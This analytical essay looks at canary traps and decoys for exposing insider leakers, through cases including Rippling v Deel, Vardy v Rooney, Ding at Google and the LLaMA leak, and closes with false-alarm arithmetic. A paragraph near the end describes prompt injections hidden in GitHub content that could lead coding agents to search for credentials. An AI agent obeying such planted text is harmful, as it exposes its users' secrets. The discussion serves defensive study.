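Intelligence services used such traps long before companies did. In his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987), Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, describes a trap the service called a "barium meal", after the liquid that patients swallow so that an X-ray can show its path through the gut. MI5 would give a suspect a distinctive piece of information and then look for signs that it had reached the other side.

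Exposing a leaker with a plant requires evidence of what reached the other side, such as intercepted messages or an agent's reports. Peter Wright, an MI5 officer, spent years looking for a Soviet agent at the top of the service and never proved who it was.

The term "canary trap" comes from Tom Clancy's novel *Patriot Games*, published the same year. Its hero, Jack Ryan, writes six versions of each summary paragraph in a secret report and gives each of the 96 numbered copies a different combination. He makes these paragraphs lurid so that reporters will want to quote them word for word. If he spreads the versions evenly, one quoted paragraph narrows the source to 16 copies, a second to about three, and a third usually to one.

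An AI developer with no idea who was leaking would need Ryan's trap, which checks a whole list of readers, but the best real cases are closer to a barium meal, which tests one suspect.

### Rippling's decoy channel

Rippling and Deel sell competing payroll and human resources software. In March 2025, Rippling sued Deel for allegedly paying Keith O'Brien, a payroll manager in Rippling's Dublin office, to pass on confidential information.

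Rippling was suspicious before it planted a canary. According to FindLaw, a reporter working on a story about Deel contacted Rippling in February 2025 and had some of its internal messages. Rippling checked who had been searching for related terms on Slack, its workplace messaging system, and found O'Brien. Roddan, one of the journalists covering the companies that month, writes in *Inside the Nasty Feud Between Deel and Rippling* that O'Brien had allegedly searched for Roddan's name 15 times and for his publication, The Information, 31 times.

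O'Brien's other searches were just as hard to justify as part of his job. He looked up "Deel" an average of 23 times a day over four months, according to Rippling's *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy, Orchestrated Long-Running Trade-Secret Theft* (2025), and searched Slack more than 6,000 times in all.

Rippling already had a suspect, and it used the plant to find out whether he was working for Deel's leaders. It wrote a letter that mentioned a Slack channel called "d-defectors" and implied that the messages there would interest Deel. The channel existed, but it was empty and nobody had ever used it. Rippling sent the letter to only three people: Philippe Bouaziz, Deel's chairman and chief financial officer; Deel's head of US legal; and an outside lawyer.

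The Tech Sales Newsletter's *Corporate espionage is a "growth hack"* quotes Rippling's complaint, which says that nobody else knew of the letter or the channel except Rippling's investigators. Within hours, O'Brien searched for the channel and opened it.

A canary trap usually plants information inside an organisation and waits for it to appear outside. Rippling instead planted information outside and used its ordinary search logs to detect when it appeared inside. The channel name "d-defectors" was a good choice because O'Brien's usual search for "Deel" wouldn't normally have brought it up, so he was unlikely to have found the channel by accident.

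The search didn't show which recipient had passed on the name, or through how many people. CTech's *Alex told me 'stay at Rippling and become a spy for Deel'* quotes passages from O'Brien's sworn statement that April, in which he says that Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, recruited him and told him what to search for. Alex Bouaziz is Philippe's son and wasn't one of the letter's three recipients.

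O'Brien says he ran the search immediately, and that within minutes Alex Bouaziz messaged him not to, because Bouaziz thought it was a "trap". If that message had arrived slightly earlier, Rippling might have seen no search and learned nothing.

The method also works only if the insider takes instructions. If an AI developer suspected that a rival was directing one of its employees, it could let the rival learn the name of a fake research project and watch for anyone searching for it. But like other decoys, this would miss an engineer who hands over only their own work.

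### The evidence beyond the search

On 12 March 2025, Rippling obtained an Irish High Court order to inspect O'Brien's devices. When an independent solicitor served the order at the Dublin office two days later, O'Brien locked himself in a bathroom and reset his phone. On 16 March, he destroyed it with an axe, according to his statement, as reported in Echo Live's *Payroll manager admits he was paid thousands to spy for rival firm*.

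He changed his mind later that month, handed over other devices and began to cooperate with Rippling's lawyers. He said he had received $6,000 in November 2024 from the wife of Deel's chief operating officer, followed by payments in cryptocurrency. He had sent Alex Bouaziz screenshots and screen recordings of Rippling's information over Telegram.

By June 2025, Rippling had much more evidence than the search for the decoy channel. Rippling's *New Evidence Shows Deel CEO Alex Bouaziz and Top Leadership Personally Directed* (2025) describes payment records, images from O'Brien's phone, and calls from a Deel lawyer to a second phone that a forensic investigator already had.

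The announcement also describes a company that was considering a move from Deel to Rippling. On 6 November 2024, O'Brien visited the Slack channel about this prospect. That afternoon, the company's founder received a WhatsApp message from someone who said he was Deel's chief executive. The founder later asked Rippling's sales team how Deel could have known "in real time". This evidence doesn't depend on the trap, though on its own it would have been easier to dismiss as a coincidence.

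### Deel's defence and the courts

Deel has denied wrongdoing from the start. In a lawsuit filed in Delaware in April 2025, it argued that O'Brien was a whistleblower who had raised concerns about Rippling's business practices, and that Rippling had pressured him into telling an "implausible" story (Claims Journal, 2025). But O'Brien said in a sworn statement that one of Deel's lawyers told him to accuse Rippling of handling prohibited Russian payments, and that he knew the accusation was false when he reported it to Ireland's central bank.

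Deel (2025) alleges in turn that a Rippling "Competitive Intelligence Manager" spied on Deel, using a fake company name to enter its platform 58 times in six months and download contracts, policies and prices.

In a 2026 court filing, Deel acknowledged the $6,000 payment but called it a one-off contribution to O'Brien's living expenses as he prepared to leave Rippling. CTech's *Fresh court documents show Deel admitted $6K payment, rejecting Rippling spy allegations* reports that Deel denied any agreement to obtain confidential information. Deel said O'Brien had shared materials, but that it hadn't reviewed most of them and none were sensitive. Rippling's *Deel's "Watchman" Refuses to Cooperate and Will Hide Overseas Too* quotes Deel's explanation that the later monthly payments were finder's fees for second-hand luxury watches, unrelated to spying.

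Deel's strongest point may be about O'Brien's credibility. He first denied sharing data and then confessed, and Deel says his agreements with Rippling gave him financial incentives and protection from legal costs. A court could reasonably treat his testimony with caution. But if Rippling's records are accurate, the timing of the letter and the search doesn't depend on his honesty, so the trap is still useful even if a jury doubts his confession.

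By late September 2026, no court had decided whether Deel ran a spy. In February, Judge Charles Breyer of the federal court in San Francisco allowed Rippling's racketeering and trade-secret claims to go ahead. At that stage, a judge asks whether the allegations would support a claim if true. Deel dropped its Delaware lawsuit in March, according to Rippling's *Facing sanctions for obstructing court orders, Deel finally unveils a defense*.

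Rippling did worse in Ireland, where it added three Deel executives to its case against O'Brien after settling with him. The High Court removed the three on 20 March 2026 because Rippling and O'Brien had no remaining dispute that the executives' presence could help settle (The Irish Times, *Deel executives can be removed as defendants in espionage case*, 2026). Deel itself had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The court also let Deel's lawyers, but not Deel, inspect O'Brien's termination agreement with Rippling.

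In September, Breyer refused to bar O'Brien's testimony. Deel had objected that O'Brien declined to answer more than 100 of its questions and requests, partly by citing his right not to incriminate himself. According to *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026), Breyer also sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration but allowed some of its false-advertising claims to continue.

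The dispute may also lead to criminal charges. The Currency's *US Justice Department opens criminal probe into Silicon Valley spy allegations* carries a Wall Street Journal report that federal prosecutors had sent grand-jury subpoenas. Deel said it wasn't aware of any criminal investigation.

### Rooney's false posts

A court has ruled on Coleen Rooney's accusation against Rebekah Vardy. Both women are married to well-known English footballers, and Vardy followed Rooney's private Instagram account. Rooney came to suspect Vardy of leaking after stories from the account kept appearing in The Sun, a British newspaper.

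Coleen Rooney posted several false stories and restricted who could see them, according to *Rebekah Vardy v Coleen Rooney* (2022), a case summary from the London barristers' chambers 5RB. She said only Rebekah Vardy's account could view them. Over several months, The Sun published three articles containing the false details. In October 2019, Rooney publicly said the leaks came from Vardy's account, and Vardy sued her for libel.

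Rooney therefore had to prove that her accusation was substantially true, and in July 2022 Mrs Justice Steyn ruled that she had. The court's summary, Judiciary of England and Wales' *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022), says that Vardy was party to the disclosure of eight posts. Three of Rooney's invented stories had been published. Two of them, about choosing a baby's sex and a flooded basement, are among the eight, but the third, about returning to television, is not. Most of the eight were ordinary posts, including one about a car crash.

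The judge relied heavily on WhatsApp messages between Vardy and her agent, Caroline Watt. *A mysterious affair solved*, by the law firm Simkins, says the messages showed the two women monitoring Rooney's account and discussing what might interest the press.

Vardy had exported the text of the conversation, but both women had lost their original copies and the pictures, videos and voice messages. Steyn concluded that the losses were deliberate and that the missing data would probably have supported Rooney's case on the baby and basement stories. The court looked for evidence of what happened after someone saw a plant, even when supposedly only one account could see it.

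That evidence mattered because tracing a leak to an account doesn't show who passed on the story. Steyn thought Watt had probably passed each story to The Sun herself, and that Vardy knew, approved and took an active part.

Rooney won because she could prove the accusation. Her public interest defence failed, partly because she hadn't given Vardy a chance to respond before publishing. That defence could also fail for an employer in England that publicly named the wrong person as a leaker based on a canary.

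### Tesla's marked emails

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said in a 2022 social media post that the company had used marked emails to identify someone who leaked in 2008. He said Tesla sent staff emails that looked identical, but each had "either one or two spaces between sentences, forming a binary signature".

If this account is accurate, a marked copy identified a leaker among many employees. But Musk gave the account 14 years later, in a couple of sentences. He didn't say how many people received the email, how much of it leaked, or whether Tesla had any other evidence against the person.

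The method also wouldn't work on every leak, because retyping removes spacing marks and web pages normally display two spaces as one. Tesla would have needed the original file, a clear image, or a web page whose underlying code still contained the extra spaces.

Valleywag, a Silicon Valley gossip site, reported a less successful attempt from the same period. Musk sent each employee a slightly different version of an email about a new confidentiality agreement. Tesla's general counsel then forwarded his own version to the staff, which gave everyone a copy they could leak without identifying themselves. It isn't clear whether this was a separate attempt or part of the episode Musk later recalled as a success.

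This mistake is easy to make when few people know about a trap. Senior colleagues who don't know about it may spoil it in the course of their normal work, but telling them is risky because one of them may be the leaker or may warn somebody.

### Mistral's leaked model

The closest public case to a fingerprinted model exposing a leaker involves the French AI company Mistral. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models.

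A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on social media. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access and said the leaked file was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model.

Mensch didn't say that the watermark had identified the employee, or even the customer. If Mistral put a different mark in each customer's copy, the mark would have identified the company, but not which of the colleagues sharing that copy had leaked it. If every copy had the same mark, it would have shown only that the model came from Mistral. The customer or the employee could also have admitted the leak.

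The public evidence doesn't establish that the watermark identified anyone, but it shows that a developer can learn of a leak quickly when the leaker posts the model openly and thousands of people examine it.

### Confirming a suspicion or finding a suspect

| Case | Suspicion before the plant or leak | Who could see the material | Time to a result | Other public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rippling | One employee, because of his searches | Three people at or advising Deel, and Rippling's investigators | Hours | Search logs, payment records, messages and a confession |
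| Rooney | One follower | One account, according to Rooney | Months | Messages, and the judge's conclusions about missing ones |
| Tesla | Apparently none | Staff, each with a different version | Unknown | None |
| Mistral | None made public | Early-access customers | Days from upload to public statement | None on how Mistral found the employee |

Rippling and Rooney each used a plant to confirm a narrow suspicion. Rooney's method couldn't have discovered anyone else, because no other follower could see the false posts. If she had suspected the wrong person, the stories would not have appeared, and she would have had to start again. Testing 40 followers one at a time, at a month each, would take more than three years. She could have tested them all at once by showing each a different story, but she would have needed 40 believable stories that The Sun would want to print.

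The results of these traps were also persuasive because only a few people knew the false facts, which left few innocent explanations for their appearance elsewhere. A small trap is also less likely to mislead honest staff. Rippling sent the false information to its rival, so it didn't have to deceive its own workforce.

An AI developer with 3,000 employees and no suspect is in the position Tesla says it was in, and the Tesla case has the weakest evidence. The developer could first use access logs, a journalist's questions or a rival's unusually good knowledge to narrow down who might be leaking, and then test the few people who remain. A plant may add little if the logs already show an employee copying secret files to a personal account. It would be more useful when the logs show strange behaviour but not where the information is going.

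In both cases where a plant confirmed a suspicion, the activity was also repeated. O'Brien searched Rippling's systems for months, and the disclosures from Rooney's account continued for years, so the defenders had time to notice a pattern, prepare a plant and wait for someone to use it. None of the four cases clearly shows a canary exposing someone who took material once and left, and none involved an employee of an AI developer taking its weights or research.

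### The traps nobody hears about

Successful traps are much more likely than failed ones to become public. Rippling described its trap because it was suing, and Rooney described hers because she was making an accusation. Musk's story was worth telling because he found the leaker. A company whose false document never appears has nothing to announce and may want to use the same trick again.

Suppose 100 organisations each set a trap and ten catch someone. If five of those successes and one of the 90 failures become public, the published record will contain five successes in six attempts, even though the true success rate is one in ten.

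Failures are also hard to recognise. When a plant produces no result, the suspect may be innocent, may have spotted the trap, or may have decided the information wasn't worth passing on. If O'Brien had received the warning before he searched for "d-defectors", Rippling couldn't have told which of these was true.

The record leaves out some successes too. A company that catches a leaker may prefer a quiet resignation to a lawsuit that would reveal its secrets and methods, and intelligence services have even more reason to say nothing.

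## Thefts and leaks found by other means

Public accounts of five other leaks don't mention a canary. An outside tip exposed Linwei Ding at Google. The AI company xAI and the chipmaker TSMC each found suspicious activity in their own records. Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public message board. Journalists showed the US government the intelligence report that Reality Winner had sent them.

Nobody can know whether canaries would have worked in these cases. Decoys might have exposed Ding more than a year earlier, and fingerprints might have shown whose copy of LLaMA was leaked. In the other three cases, canaries would probably have added little.

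### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train its AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it and the models it supported. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account. The government later counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

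Ding copied text and screenshots into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Google's software for flagging suspicious uploads relied on details such as a document's author and the internal folder it came from. According to The Wire China, a member of Google's security team testified that Ding's copying had removed those details. His uploads were also a tiny part of what Google recorded, since the software that tracked uploads and downloads logged six million events a day.

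During this period, Ding accepted a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told Google about neither.

Google came close to catching Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the company suspected that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. He told an investigator that he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case.

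Ding was in China during that conversation, while an intern swiped his badge at his office in California. Google had an alert for mismatches between where an employee logged in and where their badge was used, but according to The Wire China, the company failed to flag this one.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Two days later, he tried to open several internal documents, including some he had no permission to view. That night, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access about an hour later, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

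### What a decoy might have changed

The best place for Google to plant a decoy would have been its intranet, where Ding collected his material. A decoy with logged access would have raised an alert when he opened it, before he could strip out identifying details.

He also copied so much that he might well have copied a decoy. Suppose one in every 1,000 documents he could have chosen was a decoy, and each file he uploaded came from one document picked at random. The 129 files he uploaded on the first day would have had a 12 per cent chance of including a decoy (1 − 0.999¹²⁹), and all 1,255 files would have had a chance of about 71 per cent.

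Ding didn't choose files at random. He worked on these systems and knew much of the documentation, so he may have had little reason to open an unfamiliar file. But prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded more documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If so, he copied at least some files to meet the start-up's needs, and a decoy on the right subject might have attracted him.

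Google would still have needed a reason to take the alert seriously. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at the centre of the trial, and that some had no confidentiality notice. But the indictment says that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. If the lawyers were right, a great many employees could have opened a decoy stored alongside those documents out of curiosity, and an engineer who worked on AI chips would have had an easy explanation for reading it.

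Canaries that work outside the company would probably not have detected Ding's copying. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged trade secrets to anyone, so marked wording would not have turned up elsewhere. His copies wouldn't have contained a working beacon either, because he transferred only text and images.

On 28 December, Google's logs recorded Ding requesting documents he wasn't allowed to read, which was much like a canary alert. A refused request like this can serve part of a decoy's purpose without any false material. But this one came very late, and the outside tip arrived the same night.

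In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A triggered decoy wouldn't have provided that evidence, since it can show that someone took a file but not whom they meant to help.

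On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. Li had been one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped to train Grok, its main model. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he had access to components across the company's entire technology stack.

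xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a statement that he had returned all of xAI's documents. xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from software designed to detect and prevent data theft. That was 17 days after the copying and eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI.

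The complaint says Li admitted taking the files and trying to hide it, both in meetings with his lawyer present and in a handwritten statement. xAI accuses him of taking its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, reports that a court temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI, which then withdrew its job offer.

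If Li did take the whole code base, he would have taken any decoy in it too, even though he knew the files and had no need to search. But the decoy probably wouldn't have exposed him. Engineers routinely copy entire repositories to their computers, so an alert on every copy would go off constantly. A false credential hidden in the code would have raised an alert only if Li or somebody he gave it to had tried to use it. A sensor scanning outgoing traffic for a hidden marker might also have missed the marker, since xAI says Li compressed the files before uploading them.

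xAI's software had evidently recorded enough to reveal the theft without a canary. A quicker review of the same logs would probably have helped more. If someone had checked them when Li resigned, xAI could have confronted him while he was still an employee.

### The other xAI departures

Li was one of eight engineers and executives who left xAI in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI, and Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes xAI's allegations about some of the others. xAI said that one had copied files to a personal device, including a recording of a meeting in which Musk discussed the company's plans. It said that two had admitted keeping work chats on their own devices, and that another had tried and failed to open an internal document about data centres after starting at OpenAI.

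A honeytoken could have caught only the last of these people, because a former employee has no honest reason to use an old employer's internal links. xAI knew about that attempt without one. The employees had received the recording and the chats through their work.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or used what the employees took. She dismissed an amended version in June and didn't allow another, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

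Beck Reed Riden argues that xAI would have struggled to prove use even if the case had continued, because outsiders can't see which code contributed to a model. The firm compares this with an older case in which the software company Autodesk accused a rival of copying its code. A court let the claim proceed partly because the rival's products had "identical idiosyncrasies and bugs". Nobody had planted those bugs, but they supported the claim of copying in the same way that deliberate marks would have.

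An AI developer could plant a harmless oddity in its training code for the same purpose. Autodesk could examine its rival's programs because the rival sold them, but AI companies run their training code in private. Unless the oddity affected how the finished model behaved, it would probably be useful only after a court ordered the competing AI developer to hand over its code.

### Meta's LLaMA weights

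Meta announced its LLaMA language models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta has not publicly identified the person who leaked them.

The leaker may not have had to get anything past Meta's security, because Meta was already sending the weights to approved researchers. The four models had about 117 billion parameters in total, or about 235 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Uploading them at 100 megabits a second would take a little over five hours.

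Decoys would probably have been useless here, since an approved researcher had no need to search for anything. A fingerprint would have been much more likely to work. If each applicant's copy had carried a different mark, Meta could have examined the posted weights and probably traced them to a particular application.

This would have been harder in 2023 than it is now, because most methods needed a separate training run for each mark. Liu and colleagues' quicker method came out in 2026 and applies to mixture-of-experts models, a design LLaMA didn't use.

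Even a perfect fingerprint match would have come too late to keep the weights secret, and might have identified only a laboratory whose members shared one copy. Fingerprints might have discouraged the leaker if Meta had announced them beforehand.

### TSMC's chip process

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the most advanced chips used to train AI models. In August 2025, the company said routine monitoring had found unauthorised activity that might have exposed trade secrets. Prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer, who had joined the chip-equipment supplier Tokyo Electron, and two TSMC engineers accused of helping him. They said he had asked the two for information about TSMC's new 2-nanometre manufacturing process and photographed it, hoping to help Tokyo Electron win business.

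Photographing a screen sends no file across the company's network, so a network sensor can't detect it. A decoy with logged access could still have raised an alert, because an engineer has to open a document before anyone can photograph it. An alert would have been most likely if the requests led the engineers to documents outside their own work. If they already knew which files he wanted, they could have opened those without coming across a decoy.

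TSMC's ordinary monitoring detected the activity. A decoy might have detected it sooner, but the public record doesn't show how long the engineers had been opening the files before TSMC noticed. If each engineer's copy had contained different numbers, they would have been visible in the photographs, but TSMC would have had to obtain the photographs to compare the numbers.

### Reality Winner at the NSA

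Reality Winner had a top-secret clearance as a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Georgia. In May 2017, she printed a classified report on Russian attempts to hack US election systems and mailed it to The Intercept, a news website. An FBI affidavit says she admitted finding and printing the report even though she had no "need to know".

The Intercept gave the government a copy of the report while checking that it was genuine. The pages appeared creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand. The NSA's records showed that six people had printed the report. Investigators checked their work computers and found that Winner had exchanged emails with The Intercept. The emails were about a podcast, not the report, but with only six suspects, even weak evidence can single one out. The FBI arrested her on 3 June, two days before The Intercept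 published its story. She later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years and three months.

After publication, outside researchers found and decoded printer dots in The Intercept's scan. The FBI's affidavit doesn't mention the dots, and the NSA's print records already listed the date of printing and everyone who had printed the report.

Winner went outside her own work more clearly than anyone else in these five cases, but a decoy would probably still have missed her or produced too many false alarms to be useful. She was looking for real intelligence on a subject that was in the news every day. To attract her, the NSA would have had to plant a false report about Russian interference among the real ones, where other analysts might have read it out of interest or even relied on it.

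If each printout had contained slightly different wording, investigators could have identified her from the leaked copy without examining six people's computers. This would have saved them some work, but it wouldn't have stopped the leak. Print records worked well because few people had printed the report. Marked copies would have helped much more if 300 people had printed it, as could easily happen with a widely read safety report at an AI company.

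### Comparing the cases

In the last column of the table, "caught" means an alert would have come while the insider was still collecting the material. "Late" means a canary would have provided evidence only after the material was out, and "missed" means it would probably have provided none.

| Case | Searched or took familiar files | Actual discovery | Best place for a canary | Counterfactual judgement |
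|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Mostly familiar subjects, with some searching | Outside tip, after Google had noticed a smaller upload | Decoy design documents on the intranet | Possibly caught, up to 19 months earlier |
| Li (as alleged) | Familiar files | Log review, 17 days after the files left | False credential in the code | Probably missed |
| LLaMA | Probably files that Meta had supplied | Public post | A different fingerprint for each recipient | Late, but would probably identify the recipient |
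| TSMC (as charged) | Unclear | Monitoring of activity inside the company | Decoy process documents | Possibly caught slightly earlier |
| Winner | Searched beyond her job | Journalists contacted the government | Different wording in each printout | Late, and little better than print records |

A decoy had a reasonable chance of raising an early alert only where someone was collecting documents from shared systems over a long period. Ding is the clearest example. But his employer, Google, also missed more warning signs than the other insiders' employers did, so one more alert might not have changed much. In December 2023, Google's investigator closed the case despite evidence of an upload to a personal account and a badge in the wrong country.

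### Thefts before a resignation

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, which has studied hundreds of insider incidents, found that many people who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. They recommended searching the logs of departing employees for that period.

This rule would have worked well for xAI, since Li allegedly copied the files three days before he resigned. At Google, a 30-day search would have found only the smaller upload that the company already knew about, because Ding's main uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned. Google would have had to search back 19 months to find the rest. For the most sensitive material, it may be worth searching an employee's whole history when they leave.

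Both companies relied on the employee's word instead. Google accepted Ding's statement that he had deleted everything, and xAI says that Li's signed statement persuaded it to let him go without further investigation. Searching the logs when an employee resigns requires no false documents and can detect the theft of files the employee already knew, which decoys usually miss. It does not help against an employee who steals for years without resigning.

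CERT's work also suggests that people outside the security team often discover insiders. In 61 per cent of the 23 banking and finance incidents CERT examined in an early study with the US Secret Service, the person who detected the insider wasn't responsible for security. Some of these people were customers. Most of the cases involved money, however, and a customer will notice money missing from an account. Someone who steals a training recipe by copying it leaves the original in place, so there is no missing file to notice.

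### Thieves nobody found

These collections include only cases that somebody discovered. Ding advertised his experience at Google from a stage in Beijing. Winner had written to the news website from a work computer. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. More careful thieves are less likely to appear in court records, or may appear only after decades. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen, for example, began spying for Moscow in 1979 and kept his secret until 2001.

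Decoys can look more useful than they are if companies catch insiders who search through other teams' files more often than those who take only their own work. Suppose 50 insiders steal from AI companies, of whom 10 search and 40 take only their own work. If the companies discover half of the searchers and 5 per cent of the others, the public record will contain five searchers and two others. Searchers would then make up about 70 per cent of the known cases, although they are only 20 per cent of all the thieves.

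The bias could also make canaries look less useful than they are. Companies found Li and the TSMC engineers through ordinary monitoring, so a canary would have added little in those cases. Some undetected thieves may have kept their uploads small enough to escape notice but still had to search for what they wanted, and a decoy might have caught them.

Known cases can't show which of these errors is larger, because that depends on how the undiscovered thieves behaved. Nor can known cases show how many thieves went undiscovered. An AI developer that has never found an insider theft may have honest staff or may have failed to notice a theft.

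## False alarms and the cost of planting false information

A canary alert is weaker evidence of theft when few people at a company are stealing, and a developer can't know how many are. Advocates of canaries seldom worry about this because they expect almost no false alarms. Weinberg calls any interaction with a honeytoken an "unambiguous policy violation". *Beyond the Perimeter*, an article from the security company Horizon3.ai, goes further, saying that an alert "virtually guarantees malicious intent". Homoliak and colleagues are more careful, describing activity on a decoy system only as "suspect by nature".

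At a company where researchers may read one another's notes, a researcher who opens a planted note breaks no policy. Some canaries can also do harm without raising an alert, because an honest colleague may believe the false information.

### Innocent ways to set off a canary

Software opens files far more often than people do. A search tool reads every document to index it, and a backup program copies everything it can reach. Weinberg mentions TruffleHog and Gitleaks, two tools that search code for passwords and keys left there by mistake. TruffleHog can also try a key to see whether it still works, which would set off the alarm on a planted key just as a thief's attempt would.

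| Innocent trigger | What it may set off | Sign that it is innocent | Risk of ignoring such alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search indexing | Decoy documents, false links | The indexing account opens everything | A thief may control that account |
| Backups | Decoy documents and checkpoints | The copying follows a schedule | A thief may steal the backup |
| Security scans | False credentials, decoy documents | The security team had planned a scan | A thief may act during a scan |
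| Curious or mistaken staff | Decoy documents, false links | The person looks once and stops | A careful thief may do the same |
| Internal AI agents | Almost any canary in a folder or code repository | The user asked for something ordinary | A thief may phrase a request innocently |

A developer can reduce these alerts, but doing so can make the decoys less likely to catch a thief. If it hides decoys from the search index, for example, the indexing software will no longer set them off, but a thief who uses the search tool won't find them either.

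Grading alerts is better than ignoring some of them. In their experiment with a decoy web server, Chacon and colleagues gave mere contact with the server a low priority, partly because an insider might have connected by mistake, and gave scanning its contents a higher priority. An AI developer could similarly check the logs when someone opens a decoy, and investigate the person if they try to use the password inside it.

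AI agents complicate this grading because they can go through every step in seconds. An agent asked to fix a broken program may find a password in a file and try it. The agent may also be following instructions from someone other than the researcher who is using it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) reports a search of GitHub, a website for sharing code, for hidden text addressed to AI agents. The search found 43 attacks in comments, problem reports and proposed changes, or about one in every 3.3 million items. Nineteen targeted the projects of six organisations that had been early to let AI agents sort and review contributions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Such text could in principle make an honest employee's agent look for credentials. This would be very rare, but a developer could recognise it from records of what its agents read and what their users asked for.

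Field data on how often false alarms occur are scarce. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has run deception trials involving 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*, the agency concluded that deception can work but that organisations without a clear strategy risk "noise rather than insight". It also found a shortage of outcome-based measures. The reported findings do not include a false-alarm rate.

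A company may need careful tuning to stop its own automated systems from causing false positives, warns Andy Smith, the head of Tracebit, in ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy*. Tracebit sells canaries and took part in the NCSC's trials, so this admission goes against its own interest. Better figures may come from the NCSC, whose plans include two million honeytokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. For now, a developer would have to measure its own false-positive rate.

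### Three leakers among 3,000 employees

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why with the example of a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, both for people with a disease and for people without it. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are ill, but also flags 9,999 who are healthy. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

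The same calculation applies to an AI developer:

P(leaker | alert) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of staff who are leaking), *d* is the chance that a leaker sets off a canary during the year, and *f* is the chance that an honest employee does. Suppose three of 3,000 employees are leaking and the canaries catch half of the leakers. The table shows the result for three false-alarm rates.

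| Honest staff flagged in a year | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 83% |

Catching more leakers does little to make alerts more reliable. If the canaries caught all three leakers but still flagged 1 per cent of honest staff, only 9 per cent of alerts would be correct. The detection rate can at most double from one half, while the false-alarm rate can fall a hundredfold, which is why Axelsson called false alarms the limiting factor.

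A rate of 1 per cent isn't especially pessimistic. If an honest employee has a one in 10,000 chance of opening any particular decoy in a year, a developer with 100 decoys will reach that rate. The students in Ben Salem's experiment set off false alarms at a far higher rate in a single week, although they had planted the decoys on their own computers.

A developer would also struggle to show that its false-alarm rate was as low as 0.01 per cent. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) that its canaries would flag no honest employee in a year. One year without a false alarm is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, but at 0.1 per cent two-thirds of the alerts would be false. Showing that the rate was below 0.01 per cent would take about ten years without a false alarm.

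The base rate of leakers is even harder to measure. If there is one leaker instead of three, the share of correct alerts in the table's last row falls from 83 to 63 per cent, and if there are none, every alert is false however good the canaries are.

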